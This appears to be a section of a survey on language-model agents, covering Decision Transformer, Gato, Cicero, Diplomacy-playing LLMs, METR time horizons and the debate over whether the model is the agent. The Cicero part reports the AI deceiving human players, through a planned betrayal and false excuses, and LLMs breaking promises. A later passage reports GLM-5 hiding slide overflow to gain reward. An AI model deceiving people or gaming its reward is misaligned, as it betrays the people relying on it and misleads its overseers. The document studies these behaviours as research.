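Today's reasoning models write out their thinking without hand-written sample thoughts for each task. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) turns thinking on or off as a setting while keeping the same instructions, and its prompt contains at most two worked examples, sometimes none. Developers have moved much of what ReAct put in the prompt into the model's training.

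That study gave the models no tools, so it tested thinking without action. Agents still alternate between thinking and acting, as ReAct did. With reinforcement learning, as in ToRL and ReTool, a model can learn on its own when to do each, whereas PaLM copied the pattern from a few examples. Some programs that run models still impose the pattern, including the one that ran Claude Opus 5 in the ten-room dungeon.

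ReAct's problem of repeating the same steps has not disappeared either. ChatGPT 5.2 did this with the empty mailbox in Zork. Training on outcomes also doesn't settle the question that Verma and colleagues raised, because a correct final answer earns the same reward whether or not the written thoughts explain how the model reached it.

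## Two other designs: Gato and Cicero

ReAct's model chose its actions by writing them in words, but two other agents from 2022 worked differently. DeepMind's Gato also predicted the next token, but many of its tokens stood for button presses and motor commands. Meta's Cicero, which played the board game Diplomacy, used a language model to talk to the other players and a planning algorithm to choose its moves.

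### Asking for a score: Decision Transformer

Gato built on earlier work that treated control as sequence prediction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a network with GPT's architecture on recorded attempts at games and simulated robot tasks instead of text. The recordings were of mixed quality, and the network could not practise. Plain behaviour cloning would copy the bad attempts along with the good ones, so the researchers labelled every step with the total reward the attempt went on to earn:

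R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and T is the last step. With s for the state the agent observes and a for its action, each attempt becomes the sequence

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

The network learns to predict only the actions. To use it, a person enters a high total reward as the first item, and the network predicts an action that fits that total. After each step, the outer program reduces the total by the reward just received.

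The paper illustrates this with finding the shortest path through a network of points, where the reward is −1 at every point except the goal. In an invented example, the goal is two moves from A by way of B, or three moves by way of C and then B. A user who wants the shortest path asks for −2:

| Step | Total requested | Position | Predicted move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | A | Go to B | −1 |
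| 2 | −1 | B | Go to the goal | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | Goal | None | 0 |

If the user asks for −3, the network should go to C first. It can be trained on random walks, because a few of them take the short route by luck and their labels identify them.

This avoids the slow, step-by-step passing back of value that CALM's second network relied on. In one test, the agent had to pick up a key, cross an empty room and reach a door, with no reward until the end. After training on 10,000 random attempts, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for CQL, a leading value-based method. But behaviour cloning on only the successful attempts did just as well, at 95.1%.

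The same was true of simulated robot movement. Across eight datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 on a scale where an expert scores 100, and cloning the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7. The labels helped more when data were scarce. With 1% of the available recordings of the Atari game Pong, Decision Transformer scored 106.1 and cloning the best 10% scored 2.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

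The method also has trouble combining parts of different attempts. Suppose one recorded walk goes from A to B and then gets lost, while another goes from C through B to the goal. A value-based method can learn from the second walk that B is worth reaching and raise its estimate of A accordingly. But Decision Transformer has no example of a walk from A that earns a high total reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem, known as trajectory stitching, the method's central limitation and covers variants designed to address it. *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes other extensions that add a demonstration as a prompt or ask for a future state instead of a total reward.

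### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained a single network of 1.2 billion parameters on 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, a real robot arm, image captioning and conversation. They converted everything into one sequence of tokens:

- Text tokens use the numbers from 0 to 31,999.
- Button presses and similar choices are whole numbers below 1,024.
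- Continuous values, such as the force on a joint, fall into 1,024 equal bins between −1 and 1, numbered from 32,000. A motor command of 0.3 lands in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665.
- Images are cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which a small network turns into vectors.

Training minimises the usual next-token loss with a mask:

L(θ) = −Σₗ m(l) × log p_θ(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

The mask m(l) is 1 if token l is text or an action, and 0 otherwise, so Gato is not trained to predict its next observation. When Gato is run, the outer program gives it a recorded demonstration of the task and the current observation. Gato generates the tokens of one action, and the program converts them into a button press or a movement, then adds the next observation to the sequence.

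Reed and colleagues scored Gato on simulated tasks using a scale on which a random policy gets 0% and the expert that supplied the training data gets 100%. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks, or about three quarters of them. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games. As a chatbot, it usually gave relevant replies, but they were often superficial or wrong.

### Did Gato learn anything general?

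The experts were mostly separate reinforcement learning agents, each trained for its own environment. Reed and colleagues recorded the experts' attempts and found it best to keep those that earned at least 80% of the expert's score. They acknowledge that Gato derives from imitation learning, so someone had to solve most of the control tasks before Gato could learn them. They also acknowledge that the Atari experts still outperformed it. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey book, likewise notes that Gato did worse than the specialists on reinforcement learning tasks.

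Combining so many tasks in one network also reduced performance. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44 games, while Gato did so on 23. Reed and colleagues think a larger Gato would close some of the gap, but they had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time.

Imitation could still be worthwhile if it made new tasks easier to learn. The researchers withheld four tasks, pre-trained smaller versions of Gato on different data, and fine-tuned each version on a limited number of demonstrations.

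| New task | Best preparation | Effect of pre-training on text and images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All the data | None |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | All the data, by a small margin | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Data from the same 3D world was enough | Helpful |
| Atari Boxing | No pre-training | No benefit |

Training on text and images helped with only one of the four tasks, probably because that task's 3D world looks somewhat like a photograph. This result only weakly supports the hope that knowledge gained from language would carry over to action.

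Gato did better in a test on the real robot. Its training data included the arm stacking red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning that included 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. However, the new task used the same arm and nearly the same movements.

Unlike GPT-3, Gato could not learn a new task from its prompt. Its context window held 1,024 tokens, and one image could take more than a hundred, so it often had room for only a few moments of a demonstration. Reed and colleagues found that prompting Gato with demonstrations did not significantly improve its performance in new environments.

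Unlike a model that decides in words, Gato could produce fine movements directly, without a list of skills like SayCan's. But it needed recorded actions for every kind of body and game, and no web-sized collection of those exists. *RoboCat* (2023) followed Gato's training procedure for 253 robot tasks and had the agent generate some of its own training data. Today's vision-language-action models, discussed with SayCan, also control robots directly.

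### Cicero: a planner that talks

Diplomacy is a game for seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War. Every turn, the players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. One player's army can support another's attack, so allies are valuable, but no promise is binding. A player wins by holding a majority of the supply centres on the map. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta introduced Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), which appeared online in *Science* a week before ChatGPT launched.

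Cicero's planner first predicts what each player will do. It assumes that player i follows a policy πᵢ that maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

The first term is the value player i can expect, given the other players' policies π₋ᵢ. The second is a penalty for departing from τᵢ, the policy of a model trained to imitate people, which takes the conversation into account. At each round of the calculation, this gives an action a the probability

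πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the expected value of a against the current predictions for everyone else. The planner repeats this and averages the results.

Suppose England has promised peace, and the imitation model gives an 80% chance that it keeps its word and a 20% chance that it attacks. Keeping its word is worth 0.5 to England, and attacking is worth 0.7. (These numbers are invented.) The predicted chance of an attack is then 23% if λ is 1 and 65% if λ is 0.1. A promise affects the prediction, but it has less effect when England gains by breaking it and λ is small.

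The planner then picks Cicero's own move with a smaller λ, so the move can depart further from what its messages would suggest. The values come from self-play, in which copies of the agent play each other. Bakhtin and colleagues also kept these copies close to human play, because an earlier agent trained purely by self-play had done badly with human allies.

The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on messages from 40,408 online games. Its input includes an "intent", meaning Cicero's planned move and a move for the recipient that would help Cicero and that the recipient might plausibly make. Experts rated messages from three versions of the model, before any filtering:

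| Input to the dialogue model | Fits the board | Fits Cicero's plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Finally, a series of filters discards bad messages. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removes messages that contradict the intent, and caught 65% of those. A third estimates how the other players would respond to a message and blocks the message if sending it would hurt Cicero, for example by revealing an attack.

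### One negotiation

In an example from the paper, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. It proposes a truce so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. Bakhtin and colleagues tried three replies:

| England's reply | Planner's assessment | Cicero's move |
|---|---|---|
| It will leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic | An 85% chance that England withdraws | Pulls back the fleet and starts moving armies away from the coast |
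| It can't trust France after fighting all game | About a 90% chance that England attacks | Attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast |
| It will leave if French armies move out of Kiel and Holland | Moving them would leave France too exposed | Pulls back the fleet but keeps its armies in place |

In Cicero, the language model wrote the offer to another player, and the planner determined how much to rely on the reply. A model that chooses its actions by generating text would have to assess the risk of relying on that reply in the reasoning it writes.

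### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiations, without telling the other players which games included an AI. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. No player wrote anything during the games to suggest they had recognised it as an AI.

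### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, went further and said it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disagreed after examining Meta's game records. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because the plan came before the promise. In another game, after a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero explained its absence by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

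Cicero's design helps explain both claims. The intent tied a message to the move Cicero planned for the current turn. Its intents for later turns came from a model that imitated people, and intents did not cover statements about girlfriends. The filter for contradictions also missed about a third of them. Cicero could even break a promise that matched its plan when sent, because it revised the plan after every message.

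Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, says in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that Cicero generally did not lie about its plans. But when it was about to betray someone, the filters rejected every honest message, so it went silent. On the next turn it would often apologise and falsely claim that it had not seen the other player's message in time, presumably because people say this after a silence. Players often forgave it.

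Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often players broke commitments. In 24 new games, a program detected broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. But Cicero sent about twice as many messages as a person did, so the totals per game were close. Counting messages to all recipients, the program detected about 1.3 broken commitments per game for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each person. Only about half of the detected cases were real, and the program missed broken alliances that did not involve a specific move.

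Calling Cicero "largely honest" is therefore defensible by the standard of other Diplomacy players, but the claim about never backstabbing is not, given the North Sea game. Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. They were poor judges, however, and correctly spotted only five lies in 2,276 messages between people.

### Did talking win the games?

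Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another, in which three of the seven players could send messages. The best form of communication added only 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages, which could easily be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The test may understate how much messages help against people, because copies of Cicero were harder to persuade than people are.

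Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games with people. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. Supply centres are better evidence of Cicero's skill, because it finished with more on average than people did when playing each of the seven powers. It averaged 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria, though only 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

Cicero was less impressive as a negotiator. The researchers recorded each player's planned moves before the talking began and checked whether anyone switched to a move that another player had suggested. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero was good because it knew which moves to make, but that it did not react much to what others said. Cicero did react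 in the truce example, but May's judgment fits the results of whole games better.

Cicero's planner could compare moves by their likely consequences, while a model like ReAct's could only try to do this by writing out its reasoning. But Cicero needed a simulator, a value function and a large archive of human play, all for one game. Bakhtin and colleagues write that it considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves. It could not plan to build trust over several years of the game, or ask a question because the answer would be useful.

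### Language models at the Diplomacy board

General language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without a separate planner, though this ability is recent. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish even a minimal version. A few months later, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced an outer program that describes the board in text and lists every legal move. With it, a 24-billion-parameter model could complete whole games.

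Each model played France 20 times against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, but its lead over Kimi K2 was well within the margin of error. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Models tended to leave their armies where they were, but when Duffy and colleagues forcefully told Devstral-Small to attack, its wins rose from three games in ten to nine in ten.

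These models also broke promises. In a smaller study of four models, GPT-4o judged the messages and found that the share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. These figures can't be compared with Cicero's, which is a share of messages. Not all the broken promises were deceitful. The models broke promises of support most often, at least 66% of the time, but support orders were also the ones they most often got wrong.

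No people took part in the ranking games, so the scores don't show whether a general model could match Cicero in a human league. The study also predates the strongest models of 2026. Other researchers have kept parts of the older approach. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to choose moves in games without messages, and *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's reward model to flag proposals that are likely deceptive.

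## What the systems share and where they differ

The table compares how the main systems chose their actions and what they needed.

| System | What proposes an action | What makes the choice | Adaptation | Human data | Memory during a task | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | GPT-2 writes 30 commands | A value network trained on the game's score | Fine-tuning | 426 game transcripts | The last command and the observations around it | Game points |
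| SimpleTOD | The model writes a record of the user's wishes | The same model, but the database search is automatic | Fine-tuning | A set of 10,438 conversations | The whole conversation | Match with labels |
| RAG | Nothing, since every question triggers one search | A retriever ranks the passages | Fine-tuning | Existing questions and answers | The question and its passages | Match with a reference answer |
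| InstructGPT | GPT-3 writes a reply | The same model | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Replies to 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000 | The text in its context window | Labellers' preferences |
| WebGPT | GPT-3 writes one browser command at a time | The same model, then a reward model picks from 64 finished answers | Fine-tuning | 6,209 demonstrations, 21,548 comparisons | Saved quotes, past actions, current page | People's preferences |
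| LaMDA | The model drafts replies and queries | The same model, by predicting raters' scores | Fine-tuning | About 18,400 rated or corrected conversations | The conversation | Crowdworkers' ratings |
| SayCan | Developers list the robot's skills | PaLM's probability times the chance of success | Prompt with 17 examples | 68,000 robot demonstrations | The request and the steps so far | Votes of three judges |
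| PAL | Codex writes a program | The same model | Prompt | A handful of examples | One problem | Correct answer |
| ReAct | PaLM writes thoughts and commands | The same model | Prompt | One to six examples per prompt | The whole attempt | Correct answer or finished task |
| Gato | The network writes action tokens | The same network | Training from scratch | Little for control, since other AI agents made most recordings | 1,024 tokens | Share of an expert's score |
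| Cicero | A model of human play suggests moves | A planner estimates their value | Fine-tuning, self-play | 40,408 games | The board and the conversation | Score against people |

None of the systems in the table learned anything lasting from a task while in use. Their scores can't be used to rank them, because game points, raters' preferences and answer keys measure different things.

### Correcting the model's choices

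CALM, WebGPT and SayCan each added a second learned component to estimate something that a language model's probabilities don't measure. In CALM, it estimated the points a command would eventually earn. In WebGPT, it estimated whether people would like an answer, and in SayCan, whether the robot could perform a skill.

The three designs used these estimates differently. CALM's value network did not use GPT-2's probabilities when choosing from the list of commands, so it could pick even the least likely suggestion. SayCan multiplied its two numbers, so a very low value for either could rule out a skill. WebGPT's reward model compared whole attempts after they had finished. That works for reading web pages, which leaves little to undo, but not for a task such as booking a flight, where each of 64 attempts would make a real booking.

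Each correction took a lot of practice or human data, whereas ReAct needed only a few written examples. But ReAct had no way to stop PaLM from repeating a command that had just failed.

Agents such as those trained with ToRL combine the two approaches. Training uses a reward to improve the model's choices, and afterwards the model chooses on its own, as in ReAct. InstructGPT was trained the same way earlier, but for single replies.

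### From two seconds to 27 hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts models of different periods on one scale by asking how long a task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed skilled people on most of them, and gave them to models from GPT-2 to OpenAI's o3. For each model they fitted the formula

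p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, σ is the function used in InstructGPT's reward model, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the model's "50% time horizon".

| Model | Release or test date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds |
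| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| Best public models, on newer tasks | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It describes task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

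The increase from two seconds to 27 hours is almost 50,000-fold, or one doubling every six months. But the tasks at the two ends of the scale are very different. GPT-2's estimate depends on single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". GPT-2 got about 40% of these short tasks right, while guessing would get 25% of the four-way choices right. No model from before 2023 solved any of the longer tasks, so the first three rows are almost no evidence of how well those models could act over many steps. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues tested later models that OpenAI described as equivalent.

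In early 2026, METR had run out of hard tasks and considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it was using. The November update added much longer tasks. Changing the tasks can change the results considerably. When METR (2026) enlarged an earlier set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

The human times are uncertain too. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. All of these errors are far too small to explain a 50,000-fold increase.

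Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, though both are tenfold increases.

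The long horizons also apply to work that a program can check. METR separately asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" with newer releases such as Claude Opus 5.5.

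### How errors build up

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. A 20-step task has a 36% chance of success if each step succeeds 95% of the time, and an 82% chance if each succeeds 99% of the time. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps, the most WebGPT could take, has a 37% chance of success.

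Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data, with human working time in place of steps. If the risk of failure is constant for each minute of human work, the chance of success is

p(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The time horizon h then behaves like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

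This formula fitted the data about as well as METR's and has one number to estimate per model instead of two. It predicts that tasks an agent can do 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it can do half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The predicted 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, which would be about 23 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, if the pattern held. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

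The assumptions behind pⁿ are often false. Many steps aren't critical. In WebGPT, for example, a useless click used up only one of 100 actions. An agent can also recover from failed steps. If it notices half of them and retries each once, again with a 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 97.4% of the time, and all 20 steps succeed 59% of the time instead of 36%. The reports in Inner Monologue helped so much because they made this kind of recovery possible.

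Newer models are better at trying something else when an action fails. Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts and attributed 12 of 31 by a 2023 version of GPT-4 to repeating failed actions, compared with 2 of 32 by o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, twice as many as GPT-4, although the tasks it failed were harder.

People may be even better at recovering from mistakes. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks. If their risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, they would succeed on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord points out that averaging people of different ability could also produce this result, because the strongest account for most of the successes on long tasks.

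Because a language model reads its own earlier output, a wrong guess can lead to more wrong steps. Laban and colleagues saw this in long conversations.

Whole attempts aren't independent either. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 94% of the time. Repeated attempts would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results, so best-of-n sampling can't do much for a model that lacks some ability the task requires.

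### Larger models, more data or better methods

Good evidence supports each of the usual explanations of the progress up to 2022, which are larger base models, more data and better methods around the model. SayCan's plans improved when the larger PaLM replaced FLAN, while the robot and its skills stayed the same. In ALFWorld, Micheli and Fleuret's GPT-2 beat ReAct's far larger PaLM because it had thousands of demonstrations to learn from. The evidence for the surrounding method comes from CALM, which lost four fifths of its score when random choice replaced its value network.

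In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to express the value of methods in terms of pre-training computation. If a model pre-trained with computation C reaches some score with the help of a method, and a model without the method would need computation C′ to reach the same score, the method's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

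They estimated two gains for WebGPT. The first, about 13, reflects the value of extra demonstrations, not of the browser. Using eight times as many demonstrations improved WebGPT's answers more than increasing the model from 13 to 175 billion parameters. The second, more than 220, comes from TruthfulQA, where adding browsing and best-of-n sampling to the 760-million-parameter model helped more than moving to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training on the demonstrations took about 0.01% of the computation used for pre-training, and training the reward model took about the same amount.

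The second estimate is less impressive than it looks. Larger GPT-3 models were hardly better than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, which Lin and colleagues built around the errors that models pick up from human writing. Davidson and colleagues warn that a very high gain may only mean that more pre-training doesn't help on the chosen test. Their cost estimates also exclude human labour, and WebGPT needed about 5,100 hours of it.

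Gains from other methods varied widely from test to test:

| Method | Largest gain | Where it helped little | Extra training, as a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Over 26, on a set of language tests | About 2 on two other tests | None |
| Chain of thought | Over 67, on joining letters from words | Less on most other tests | None |
| Toolformer | Over 20, on facts, math and dates | No clear gain in translation | 0.1% |
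| InstructGPT | Over 3,900, on labellers' preferences | No gain on many older tests | 0.31% |

InstructGPT's figure combines two separate gains and measures what the model was trained to improve. The prompting methods require extra compute when the model runs rather than during training. Chain of thought, for example, can increase the compute needed for each answer tenfold.

It makes no sense to credit fixed shares of the progress in agents to the models and the methods, because each depended on the other. GPT-2 couldn't write commands that CALM's games accepted without fine-tuning, and no amount of pre-training lets a model open a web page without software to carry out its commands. Chain of thought and PAL, in turn, did little for weak models.

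Yao's own view changed over time. In the thesis acknowledgements, Yao recalls telling an adviser in 2019 that GPT-2 "should just solve text games", and adds that Zork I was still unsolved in 2024. *The Second Half*, published a year later, divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the agent's prior knowledge. Researchers had long concentrated on the algorithm, but Yao concludes that prior knowledge mattered most and the algorithm perhaps least.

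Yao also explains there why thoughts are useful even though they change nothing outside the model: the agent has learned from pre-training which thoughts are worth having. Without that knowledge, adding thoughts to its options would be like taking a choice between two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars, and adding an unlimited number of empty boxes, which would make the choice hopeless.

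David Silver's plan for an agent that learns only from experience is based on the opposite view from Yao's. The record up to 2022 supports Yao, since the agents that could take up a new task from a few examples all relied on large pre-trained models. That record is weaker evidence about later agents. Reinforcement learning has since greatly improved agents that already had knowledge from pre-training, as with Nemotron 3 Ultra on tau-bench, and nobody has run a comparable agent without that knowledge.

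### Is the model the agent?

Researchers also disagree about which part of these systems, if any, should be called an agent. In *Simulators*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a model such as GPT-3 is better understood as a simulator rather than an agent, because its pre-training rewards only accurate prediction. The model can convincingly continue a character's plans, but the goal behind them belongs to the character, just as the laws of physics govern everything a person does but do not have that person's goals. LaMDA's answers in the character of Mount Everest fit this description well.

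In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that language models infer, imperfectly and to some extent, what the author of a passage believes and intends. The people who wrote the training text hold different beliefs and want different things, so these inferences help a model predict the text. When GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck after a broken mirror, it was continuing the text as a superstitious author might. On this account, the model contains something like a set of goals, but it is an estimate of the author's goals rather than the model's own, and a different passage can replace it.

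Engineers usually apply the word "agent" to the whole system. Kwa and colleagues define an AI agent as a model together with its outer program, and Yao describes the language model as something the agent's source code calls. In CALM, the clearest example, GPT-2 suggested what a player might type, and only the value network was trained to pursue points. Lambert reports an NVIDIA experiment in which a different outer program raised a model's score ninefold, which also suggests that the model is only one part of the agent. One could object that a model without its outer program is still an agent, just as a person who loses the use of their hands is.

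The simulator account is most convincing for base models. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights according to results. For example, when GLM-5 learned to hide the overflow on its slides, it was learning how to get a reward rather than how to predict text. A defender of the account could reply that training had only made one kind of character much more likely. This dispute is partly about words, but experiments can test whether a model keeps pursuing the same ends when its instructions and outer program change. In Diplomacy, forceful instructions were enough to make Devstral-Small switch from passive to aggressive play, so its passivity was probably not a fixed aim.

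Which system came first also depends on the definition. Yao calls CALM the first work to build an agent with a language model. SimpleTOD was published five months earlier and could be called the first instead, if writing a record that triggers a database search counts as acting. Yao then reserves the term "language agent" for systems that reason in words to get from observation to action, which excludes CALM and favours ReAct. In a later figure in the same thesis, Yao uses the term more loosely, for systems that turn observations into text and have a language model choose the action. Micheli and Fleuret's GPT-2 already did that in ALFWorld in 2021, without generating any reasoning text.
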